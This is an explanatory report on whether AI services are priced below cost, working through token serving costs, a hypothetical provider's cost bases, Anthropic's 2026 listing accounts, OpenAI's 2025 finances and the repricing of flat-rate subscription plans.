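# Institutions that restructure around AI services priced below cost

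## What does it mean to price an AI service below cost?

Firms, schools and governments buy AI services to draft text, write software, answer customers and process forms. The software runs on the seller's computers, and the buyer pays a subscription or a charge for use. Some buyers have since cut staff, let skills lapse or retired older systems, relying on the service to stay affordable. The usual reason to doubt that it will, given in Axios' March 2026 news article *Don't get used to cheap AI*, is that AI companies attract users with low prices that cannot last, as Amazon and Uber once did. Judging that claim requires an estimate of what an AI service costs to provide, which depends heavily on which expenses are counted.

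### Tokens, training and inference

The models behind most of these services process text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Software developers' programs call a model through an interface known as an API, and the provider, the company selling access to the model, usually charges the developers a published list price per million tokens. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives the price of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and $20 per million output tokens (the text the model generates).

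Training a model and running it are separate expenses. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model performs well. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many customers later use the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use.

Output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens because the hardware generates them one at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can process all of a request's input tokens in one parallel pass, but each output token depends on the tokens before it and so needs its own pass. In every pass the chip has to load the model's parameters from memory again, and most of its arithmetic capacity sits unused while it waits. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. Generating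 output used about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, against probably 50% or more for processing input, so input should cost about a third as much.

Published prices show a wider gap than Erdil's ratio of three, which was for a different and older model. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note from the investment research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) reported a ratio of five for Claude Opus 4.8 and six for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed the gap to physics rather than to a choice of margin.

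Long conversations also raise the cost, because the chip must reread a stored record of the whole exchange for each new token. For one large model with 100,000 tokens of history, Erdil calculated that this rereading alone would cost about $6 per million output tokens. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, routinely build up such histories. This supports the warning in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) that equal numbers of tokens can require different amounts of physical resources.

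### Three ways to count the cost

Halyard, a hypothetical AI provider, charges $10 per million tokens. For simplicity, the price is the same for input and output. Its paying customers use a trillion tokens a month, so its monthly revenue is $10 million.

Halyard's marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more request. With its servers nearly full, another million tokens costs $3 in server rent and electricity, so each additional million sold brings in $7 more than it costs.

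The direct cost of delivery is the total cost of running the service. Halyard spends $3 million serving paying customers, $2.4 million on the 0.8 trillion tokens used by customers of its free version, and $1.6 million on servers that sit idle at night to be ready for the morning. These costs total $7 million, leaving $3 million of its $10 million revenue, a gross margin of 30%.

The fully loaded cost also includes $9 million for training and research and $4 million for staff, offices and sales. By this measure, Halyard spends $20 million to earn $10 million.

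| Cost basis | Monthly cost | Cost per million paid tokens | Result at a price of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $3 million | $3 | $7 profit |
| Direct cost of delivery, free users included | $7 million | $7 | $3 profit |
| Fully loaded cost | $20 million | $20 | $10 loss |

These proportions are close to those of real companies. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its spending at $9.7 billion, including $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that free users took 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing in 2025, and that the company's products had a gross margin of about 30% late that year but made a loss after research costs.

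Whether Halyard sells below cost therefore depends on the cost basis, and the basis matters for predicting its future prices. Suppose paid use triples while the free version, idle servers, research and staff cost the same as before. Revenue is then $30 million and cost $26 million, so Halyard makes a profit on the fully loaded basis without changing its price. Had it charged $2, below its marginal cost, every further million tokens would have added a dollar to the loss, and only a higher price or cheaper serving could have made it profitable.

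The more optimistic version is weak because it assumes a flat research budget. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, but earned only about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model.

Gross margins are also less comparable than they look, because companies differ in which costs they count as direct. If Halyard booked its free users as a marketing expense, its gross margin would rise from 30% to 54% with no change in the business. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computing infrastructure, points out that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, leaves the GPUs and data centres themselves out of its cost of goods sold.

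### Idle machines

Halyard's $3 also depends on how many requests it processes at once. A rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it serves one request or two hundred, and a single pass through the parameters can serve a batch of requests. In Erdil's model, each request added to the batch lowers the cost per token until arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters. He ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, on a GPU costed at $6.98 an hour and varied only the number of requests arriving each second. At one request a second, a million output tokens cost $7.60. At ten requests the figure was $0.79, at twenty-five $0.37, and at a hundred, with the machine full, $0.31. The relation behind these numbers is

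cost per token = cost per token at full load ÷ U

where U, the utilisation, is the share of its maximum output that the machine achieves. At one request a second it produced about 255 tokens a second out of a possible 6,238, so U was about 4% and the cost was 24 times the minimum.

No chat service could sell at that minimum, because the typical user would have waited more than two and a half seconds for the first word. A service that promised to start nearly every reply within 0.3 seconds would have had to limit itself to around twenty-five requests. Patil's costs are higher than a well-run service's would be because he used random prompts and switched off the reuse of repeated text. His models are also small. For these reasons, his dollar figures do not carry over to the large commercial models, but idle time raises the cost per request in the same way for both.

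A large provider can therefore run a model for less than its customers could, even without a subsidy. It pools demand from many trades and time zones to keep its machines busy, which a school district or town council running its own server can't easily do. Patil's example is Mixtral 8x7B, another downloadable model, which cost $15.25 per million output tokens to run at one request a second. That is slightly more than the $15 list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer commercial model.

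A price that covers the cost of a full server may not cover the cost of one left half empty by falling demand. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, while much of its revenue comes from usage that no long-term contract secures. Kahn (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that a slowdown would put heavy pressure on its margins.

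### Why the price list is a poor guide

Outsiders see prices and have to guess at costs. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives a toy example in which two providers charge $0.06 and $0.07 per token for work that costs them $0.01 and $0.04. If they had to bid against each other, the price could fall by a third, from $0.06 to $0.04, without any subsidy, because the lower-cost provider would still collect four times its cost.

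List prices are also a poor guide to providers' revenue. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its servers cost $87,072 for one day, and that it would have earned $562,027 that day if it had billed every token at the list price of its R1 model. Its actual revenue was lower, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* explains, because its website and app were free, another of its models sold for less, and it gave discounts at night. The cost figure covers server rental but not training.

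Outsiders can best estimate the cost of serving a model when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its parameters and run it. Several companies host the same model, so if one charges well above cost, the others can undercut it. Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, notes that hosts charge around 87 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which he takes to be close to the cost of serving it. This method doesn't work for Claude or GPT models because their parameters aren't public.

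Rolfes estimated that a leading model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. At that cost, Claude Opus 4.8, priced at $25, earned a gross margin of about 70%, while Meta's Muse Spark, priced at $4.25, lost money on every sale. But he applied the same serving cost to large and small models. By his estimate, OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost money at $6, and within two weeks OpenAI had cut its price to $1.20. OpenAI may have chosen to sell at a sixth of cost, but it seems more likely that Luna cost far less than $7 to serve.

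### Where a low price comes from

Where a price really is low, someone or something makes up the difference, and there are four main candidates.

With an investor subsidy, the provider sells below cost and covers the gap with money it has raised. A shrinking pile of investors' cash is the sign of this subsidy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the $141 billion Anthropic had raised with the $131 billion it still held. Any investor subsidy for its prices up to then came out of the difference of about $10 billion, which also covered everything else the company had spent beyond its income.

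In a cross-subsidy, other customers or products cover the loss. Rolfes's example is Meta, whose advertising business can fund a model sold near or below cost indefinitely without outside capital. Flat-rate plans, which charge a fixed monthly fee for any use within their limits, do something similar on a small scale. At Halyard's $3 per million tokens, a $20 subscriber is profitable up to about 6.7 million tokens a month, and light users cover the losses on those who use more. Identifying a cross-subsidy requires accounts broken down by product or customer group, to show a loss-making part within a profitable total, and few providers publish them.

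Supplier discounts and credits shift the loss from the AI provider to its supplier. Axios mentions reports that Microsoft sold computing to OpenAI at below-market rates. The test is whether the provider pays less for an hour of GPU time than an unrelated customer would, but outsiders usually can't check this. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, even though more than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces.

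The remaining explanation is true efficiency, where the provider uses less hardware per token. The evidence for it is that competitors without rich backers can match the price and keep it there. Woolf's timeline of price changes in 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the reason for a cut. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with input and output prices 20% below its predecessor's, and said the new model needed less computing to serve. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% five weeks after announcing the model, when a DeepSeek model would otherwise have been better value. Better serving software, a thinner margin or a subsidy could explain OpenAI's cut, and Rolfes calls these explanations "indistinguishable on a sheet".

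### Selling low on purpose

A seller can have good reasons to accept losses for a while. Low prices win customers from rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, describes how OpenAI used deep discounts to draw business away from Anthropic at the software companies Replit and Rippling. Extra volume also fills idle servers, and the provider learns how people use the product while they build their working habits around it.

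Suppose Halyard sells to a school district for a year at $2 per million tokens, a dollar below marginal cost, and then raises the price to its normal $10. It recovers the year's loss in under two months, but only if the district stays. If a comparable service is available at $4, the district leaves and Halyard doesn't recover the loss. Woolf thinks programmers can try a competing model by changing a setting, so what economists call lock-in, the difficulty of switching, would have to come from the institution's own staffing, records and routines.

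The worry about cheap AI depends on four claims: providers sell below cost; institutions respond by cutting the staff, skills and systems they would need to do the work themselves; prices later rise; and the institutions cannot go back. Each claim needs its own evidence. A provider can lose money for years, counting all its costs, and never raise prices if growth or cheaper serving closes the gap. Prices can also rise without any earlier subsidy, because chips run short or competitors drop out, and an institution that has let its staff go is then just as exposed. Some institutions would have made the same cuts even at twice the price. Going back is rarely impossible, but an institution has to weigh the cost of rehiring and rebuilding against the new price, which may still be lower than the old wage bill.

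## Do AI developers lose money on what they sell?

Until late October 2026, most arguments about AI companies' costs relied on leaks and outside estimates. Then Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which had to include its accounts. The 26 October version covered results up to the end of June and included the company's first quarterly operating profit. An amendment on 2 November added results for July to September, when Anthropic made an operating loss again.

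Neither result shows whether customers pay less than it costs to serve them, because both include the cost of building the next models. The accounts do make it fairly clear that in 2026 Anthropic's customers as a group paid well over what it cost to serve them, and roughly what it cost to run the whole company. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look far worse, and the figures for most other developers aren't public.

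### Anthropic in 2026

The revenue and third-quarter figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The second quarter's computing bill comes from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The first-quarter costs are the totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
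|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | about −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic's compute costs cover training new models as well as serving customers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO*. After subtracting all of those costs, the company still kept 52% of its second-quarter revenue and 42% of its third-quarter revenue. Serving customers took only part of that compute, so its margin after only the compute used to serve them must have been higher. Other direct costs, such as customer support, would lower that margin, but they would have to exceed 42% of revenue to produce a loss in either quarter.

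A year earlier the same test gave the opposite result. In the first nine months of 2025 Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and earned $2.5 billion. daily.dev's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, which summarises an investigation by the writer Ed Zitron, put the company's bills from Amazon alone at 88% to 227% of its monthly revenue during 2025. Zitron concluded that costs rose in line with revenue, so only dramatic price increases could make the business sustainable.

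He was right about the size of the 2025 bills, but the prediction was less accurate. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times that of the year before, while its compute spending was only 4.3 times as high. It also lowered its prices over the same period. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, slightly more than the third-quarter operating loss.

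An average can hide a product that loses money, so it helps to split revenue by type of customer. According to Sacra, customers who pay for what they use brought in $26.3 billion in those nine months, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. All of Anthropic's compute cost $18.8 billion, so revenue from usage-based customers alone exceeded it by $7.5 billion. Subscribers on flat-rate plans may have cost more than they paid, but it is hard to see how usage-based customers, taken together, could have.

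The largest losses in the filings have little to do with selling services below cost. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, accounting rules treat the increase in what the noteholders would receive as a loss to the company. This accounted for $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss, but no cash left the company, and Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively shares already. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

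### The third quarter, item by item

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it rented under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The adjusted result depends a good deal on how each item is excluded.

The reported margin is −3.3%, a loss of $567 million divided by revenue of $16,956 million. Removing the $2,000 million donation charge turns the loss into a profit of $1,433 million, or 8.5% of revenue. This adjustment is fair for judging prices because the charge has nothing to do with answering customers' requests.

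For the short-term compute, however, the fair adjustment removes only the premium, meaning the extra amount Anthropic paid because it rented at short notice. Removing the full $5.0 billion would turn the loss into a profit of $4,433 million, a margin of 26.1%, but it would treat the machines as free while keeping the revenue they helped to earn. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3,333 million on long contracts, $1,667 million less, and the quarter would have ended with a profit of $1,100 million. A premium of only 13% would have explained the whole loss.

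| Third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | −$567 million | −3.3% |
| Without the donation charge | $1,433 million | 8.5% |
| Short-term compute at long-term prices, assuming a 50% premium | $1,100 million | 6.5% |
| Both of these adjustments | $3,100 million | 18.3% |
| Without any short-term compute | $4,433 million | 26.1% |
| Without any short-term compute or the donation charge | $6,433 million | 37.9% |

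The last two rows are there as a warning, since anyone who subtracts the items Anthropic named will arrive at them.

The company prefers to report an adjusted operating margin, which was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. This figure counts the cost of short-term compute but excludes the donations and the shares that employees receive as part of their pay. The 15% margin implies that those shares came to roughly $1.1 billion for the quarter. Excluding them seems generous to the company, because employees who received no shares would presumably want more salary, so 8.5% is probably the better guide to the quarter's underlying result.

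These choices can decide whether a forecast looks right. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. The reported operating result fell short of that by over $1.5 billion, but the forecast would have been correct without the donation charge.

### What the 85% margin can mean

A much higher figure, 85%, has circulated since the first filing. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information, Palazzolo presented it as an answer to people who doubt that AI companies can make money.

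The 85% margin must exclude much of the company's computing bill. On second-quarter revenue, an 85% margin would leave $1.7 billion for costs, but compute alone came to $5.6 billion. The margin of the whole business was 8% in its best quarter. If the 85% covers all customers, it must exclude more than two thirds of the compute, most likely training and research. If it covers only some customers, perhaps those who buy through the API, it also excludes the compute that everyone else used.

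The 85% margin may or may not include the costs of free users and idle machines, and the company's totals alone don't show which. The difference can be large, as it was when Halyard moved the cost of its free users into its marketing budget. The 85% is best read as the margin on serving some or all paying customers, before training costs. It shouldn't be quoted as Anthropic's gross margin without a definition.

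DeepSeek's figures for a single day work out to a margin of 84.5%, but a margin that large can easily arise when the figures leave out training costs and count free use as revenue at list prices.

Other estimates for Anthropic fall well below 85%. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026), the research firm that published Rolfes's note, used data on compute spending to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That is close to the 52% that remains when all compute is counted as a cost of serving customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the margin on inference alone rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, in work that the economist Brad DeLong reposted in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. Rolfes also arrived at about 70%, for Claude Opus 4.8 at its list price. Much of the gap between 44% and 85% probably comes from differences in how much of the company's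 compute is counted as a cost of serving customers.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is not publicly traded, but Zitron reported its audited 2025 financial statement and the *Financial Times* verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 in costs for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion.

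That doesn't mean each sale lost money. If the 30% gross margin that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for late 2025 had held all year, delivering the service would have cost around $9 billion, and the remaining $25 billion would have gone on research, training, staff and sales. Anthropic's ratio of spending to revenue in 2025 was not much better. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it spent about $2.15 for every dollar it earned, but it reported an operating profit two quarters later. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) had argued in March that both companies were following the standard playbook of technology startups, and Anthropic's profit the next quarter fit that view.

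OpenAI has a harder path to profitability because it serves a huge number of people who pay nothing. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and its free users take up a large share of the company's inference computing. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version and in its cheap Go plan, and the revenue would cover part of the cost of serving some of those users.

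OpenAI's costs also depend heavily on Microsoft, its supplier and one of its biggest shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI booked as cost of revenue, and close to half of the entire $34 billion. If Microsoft gave OpenAI the below-market rates that Axios mentioned, serving customers would have cost more at market rates than OpenAI's accounts show.

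Much less evidence is available for 2026. OpenAI filed draft listing papers on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, but by July it had reportedly postponed the listing until 2027. Private companies don't have to publish quarterly accounts, so the only public measure is run-rate revenue, a projection that usually multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison 2026). Brookhart and colleagues put the two companies' combined run-rate revenue at about $100 billion in July. Sacra estimates Anthropic's share at $65 billion, which leaves roughly $35 billion for OpenAI, compared with the $13 billion it earned in all of 2025. Growth on that scale could have closed much of the gap between revenue and costs, as it did at Anthropic. But OpenAI also cut some prices by as much as 80% in the same period, and run-rate revenue doesn't measure costs.

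### Developers inside larger companies

Google, Microsoft and Meta publish accounts, but their AI models are one activity among many. Even if Google published a separate profit figure for its Gemini models, it might not mean much. Google trains and runs Gemini on chips it designed, in its own data centres, so the cost of serving a request depends on what one part of the company notionally charges another. The income is just as hard to separate, because Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software and Android phones, where it may bring in advertising revenue or keep customers subscribed.

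The large companies also earn money from the developers they compete with. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to pay Google's cloud business at least $121.3 billion for hosting. Nearly $17 billion of OpenAI's 2025 costs was income for Microsoft. A developer can therefore lose money while its supplier profits, and an institution that buys Claude or GPT models through one of these clouds is dealing with both companies.

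Meta's position is the simplest, because its advertising income can cover a model's losses. Customers of a model with such backing have little reason to fear that the money will run out, and more reason to worry that the parent company will lose interest.

Some Chinese developers also belong to bigger groups. Alibaba, for example, is an online retailer and a cloud provider. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are more specialised, and their leading models are open-weight.

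### What independent hosts charge

An independent host of an open-weight model has no training costs to recover, and competition from others running the same model keeps its price close to cost. It also has no obvious way to recover losses from selling below cost. Fireworks, one such host in the United States, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on American servers and promises not to keep customers' data.

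Goedecke found DeepSeek-V4-Pro hosted for about 87 cents per million output tokens, which allows a rough comparison with commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 sells for $20, or 23 times as much, so Anthropic would lose money at that list price only if Opus cost more than 23 times the host's price to serve. At an 85% margin, Opus would cost $3.00 to serve, about three and a half times the host's price, which is believable for a larger model. If it costs $6 to $8, as Rolfes estimates, the margin would be between 60% and 70%.

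The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, many customers pay less than the list price, and the hosts may not be covering their costs either. On the last point, Rolfes argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving, and that private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, funds the gap. If cheap loans keep the rental price of GPUs too low, every host passes on the same subsidy, and competition between them won't reveal it.

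If he is right and the true cost of serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro is twice what the hosts charge, Opus would still have to be more than eleven times as expensive to serve as DeepSeek-V4-Pro before its list price fell below cost. An error that large would not change the conclusion about expensive models, but it would undermine the one about cheap models, because a host that charges 87 cents and aims for a thin margin would lose money if its costs were only slightly higher than it believed. An institution that has built its work on the cheapest models therefore has more reason to ask who is paying than one that buys Claude by the token.

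### Costs that lie ahead

The argument that AI is still subsidised rests on three costs larger than that of producing tokens: training, the computing capacity that developers have promised to buy, and the return that investors expect. It can hold even if each token sells for more than it costs to produce.

Developers' accounts already include the cost of training. It seems right to count it, because a developer that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, though some analysts set it aside as an investment. Counting it brings Anthropic's high margin on serving down to an operating margin of 8% in one quarter and −3% in the next.

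| Costs counted | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute, including training | 52% | 42% |
| All operating costs except share-based pay and donations | 19% | 15% |
| All operating costs | 8% | −3% |

Most of Anthropic's commitments are still to come. The November amendment lists $895.4 billion in purchase contracts and leases, of which Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts in the October version, and Anthropic must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. By comparison, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue.

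Commitments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over those months, which would not cover the commitments and would leave nothing for salaries. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Revenue was still growing in the autumn, and Sacra estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, but the latest accounts run only to 30 September.

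Investors' expectations are larger still. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two days earlier, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company had estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would have raised at most $74 billion, including the extra shares its banks could buy. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A 10% annual return on $1.5 trillion is $150 billion, while four times Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit, excluding the donation charge, is less than $6 billion. PitchBook had calculated that even the earlier valuation of $965 billion assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins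 of 40% to 50%.

People who say AI is subsidised usually have some of these costs in mind, while people who say it isn't usually mean the margin on serving. Both can be right about Anthropic. Its customers pay more than their requests cost, and its shareholders have funded research and capacity that today's prices couldn't pay for at this speed. OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit the same description, with a thinner margin on serving and investors covering a much larger amount.

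The two kinds of cost affect customers differently. A price below the cost of serving has to rise eventually unless serving gets cheaper. If Anthropic's returns disappoint its shareholders, the share price falls. Customers don't have to make up the difference, although management will surely be tempted to charge them more.

Compute commitments could push prices in either direction. In the third quarter Anthropic was short of capacity and paid a premium to get more, which is a reason to raise prices. Once the long contracts begin, the machines will cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so if demand falls short, Anthropic may do better to cut prices to fill them. The worst case for customers is a provider that can't meet its payments, but Anthropic isn't close to that. At the end of September, before the proceeds of the listing, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and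 available credit, more than twice what its commitments require over the following year.

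## Were flat-rate AI plans subsidised, and what happened when they were repriced?

If Anthropic loses money on any of its paying customers, they are probably the subscribers on its flat-rate plans, which cost $20, $100 or $200 a month. Since mid-2025 several sellers of such plans have changed the terms, mostly by giving subscribers less for the same fee.

### How a flat fee pools light and heavy users

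Suppose Halyard, the invented provider that spends $3 to serve a million tokens, sells a $20 plan to three kinds of subscriber.

| Subscriber | Tokens a month | Cost to Halyard | Result on a $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 million | $3 | $17 profit |
| Regular | 4 million | $12 | $8 profit |
| Heavy | 40 million | $120 | $100 loss |

If 30% of subscribers are regular users, a share h are heavy users and the rest are light users, the average cost per subscriber is

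0.3 × $12 + (0.7 − h) × $3 + h × $120 = $5.70 + $117h

The average cost per subscriber reaches the $20 fee when the share of heavy users, h, is 12.2%. Halyard earns $8.45 per subscriber if 5% are heavy users and loses $9.10 if 20% are. As long as the share stays below 12.2%, the other subscribers' fees cover the loss on heavy users.

Agents can make a profitable plan lose money even if its subscribers stay the same. If the heavy users start running agents overnight and triple their use to 120 million tokens, each heavy user costs Halyard $360, and the plan loses money once these users make up more than 4% of subscribers.

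Raising the fee is a risky way to stop the losses, because light users have the least reason to stay. With 15 heavy, 30 regular and 55 light subscribers, Halyard loses $325 a month at a $20 fee. At $25 it would make $175 if everyone stayed, but it would lose $485 if 30 of the light users left.

A limit works better. If Halyard keeps the $20 fee and caps each user at 10 million tokens, a heavy user costs at most $30, and the plan makes $1,025. If all 15 heavy users leave because of the limit, it makes $1,175.

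### What the $14,000 figure measures

The most quoted evidence for a subsidy comes from SemiAnalysis. In June 2026 the firm bought every paid tier from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and calculated what the tokens would have cost at API list prices. Codesota (2026) reports the results.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Maximum use at list price | Ratio |
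|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20 |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 40 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 70 |

The old rule of thumb was that a $200 plan allowed at most about $2,000 of use, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. The most expensive plans therefore offer the largest discount relative to list prices.

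OpenAI may spend less than $14,000 on such a customer because the list price includes a profit, as a ChatGPT user quoted in TechRadar's *People are starting to think ChatGPT is too cheap* pointed out. The cost of a fully used plan is its value at list price multiplied by one minus the gross margin on API sales. Dividing the $200 fee by that cost gives the share of the allowance a subscriber can use before the provider loses money.

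| Assumed margin at list price | Cost of a fully used ChatGPT Pro 20x | Break-even use | Cost of a fully used Claude Max 20x | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14,000 | 1.4% | $8,000 | 2.5% |
| 50% | $7,000 | 2.9% | $4,000 | 5.0% |
| 70% | $4,200 | 4.8% | $2,400 | 8.3% |
| 75% | $3,500 | 5.7% | $2,000 | 10.0% |
| 85% | $2,100 | 9.5% | $1,200 | 16.7% |

A fully used ChatGPT Pro 20x plan would break even only at a margin of 98.6%, well above even the 85% that has circulated for Anthropic. So the heaviest subscribers almost certainly cost more than they pay, though how much more is uncertain.

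The 75% row matches figures that the press has treated as findings. TechSpot reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that Anthropic breaks even at about 10% use on its top plan and 20% on the cheaper ones, and OpenAI at 5.7% and 11.4%. All four numbers follow exactly from the measured ratios and a 75% margin for both companies, so they seem to rest on assumed costs rather than observed ones. The gap between the companies comes entirely from OpenAI's more generous limits, although TechSpot infers that OpenAI's margin is thinner. If OpenAI's true API margin were 50%, its top plan would start losing money at 2.9% use.

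Few subscribers run coding agents until the limit stops them, so the maximum is also a poor guide to the average. DSHR's Blog (2026) mentions estimates that the platforms spend $8 to $14 for each dollar of revenue, but acknowledges that the list-price comparison doesn't reveal the real cost of tokens. That range is too high for Anthropic, even for subscriptions alone. Subscribers paid it $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if they had used all $18.8 billion of its compute, including the compute used for training, they would have cost it $2.72 for each dollar they paid.

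Subscribers must have used much less than the total compute, because usage-based customers needed compute too. At a 75% margin, serving those customers cost about $6.6 billion of the $26.3 billion they paid. That leaves at most $12.2 billion for subscribers, free users and training combined, or $1.77 per dollar of subscription revenue. At the same margin, a subscriber who used their full limit would cost $5 to $10 per dollar paid. Average use was therefore far below the maximum, though the accounts don't show whether it was low enough for the plans to make money.

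OpenAI has published nothing comparable for 2026. Its usage limits are looser, but it may also have more light users, so it could be making or losing money on the average subscriber.

### Companies on personal plans

Some businesses use these plans. In February 2026, 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal consumer plans, according to Axios, citing data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses. The rest went through business tiers, which earn OpenAI a higher margin.

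The 28% figure covers only companies that pay through Ramp, and it is a share of spending. Because a dollar buys more seats on a cheaper plan, the share of employees could be higher or lower, depending on how many had the $200 version.

Personal plans are an unreliable basis for a company's work. The employer has no negotiated contract fixing the terms, and one employee's unused allowance can't go to a colleague who has run out. Employees who use a chatbot all day are also likely to be among the heavy users, whom a provider gains least by keeping. If the terms change, the employer may hear about it from its staff rather than from the provider.

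### Cursor, June 2025

Companies that resell other developers' models had to reprice early because their costs are much closer to list price. OpenAI pays only for the computing when it serves its own subscribers, while an independent software company that buys the same tokens through the API pays the list price, minus any discount it can negotiate.

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, used to include 500 fast requests a month in its $20 Pro plan. A request that set off a long chain of edits could count the same as a short question. On 16 June 2025 the company replaced the quota with $20 of use of the leading models at API prices. Customers who had expected nearly unlimited use ran out within days or faced unexpected charges. On 4 July the company apologised for how it had handled the change and offered refunds for unexpected charges made since 16 June.

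The fee didn't change, but customers who gave the editor long tasks got much less for it, while those who asked short questions got about as much as before, or more.

### Claude, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic announced weekly limits on its paid Claude plans in late July 2025 and applied them from 28 August, on top of existing limits that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan, and that some people kept its coding tool, Claude Code, running 24 hours a day. Subscribers on the more expensive plans could buy more usage at API rates.

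SemiAnalysis got $8,000 of use from a $200 plan in tests run with weekly limits in force. The 2025 limits removed the most extreme cases but left the maximum value of use far above the fee.

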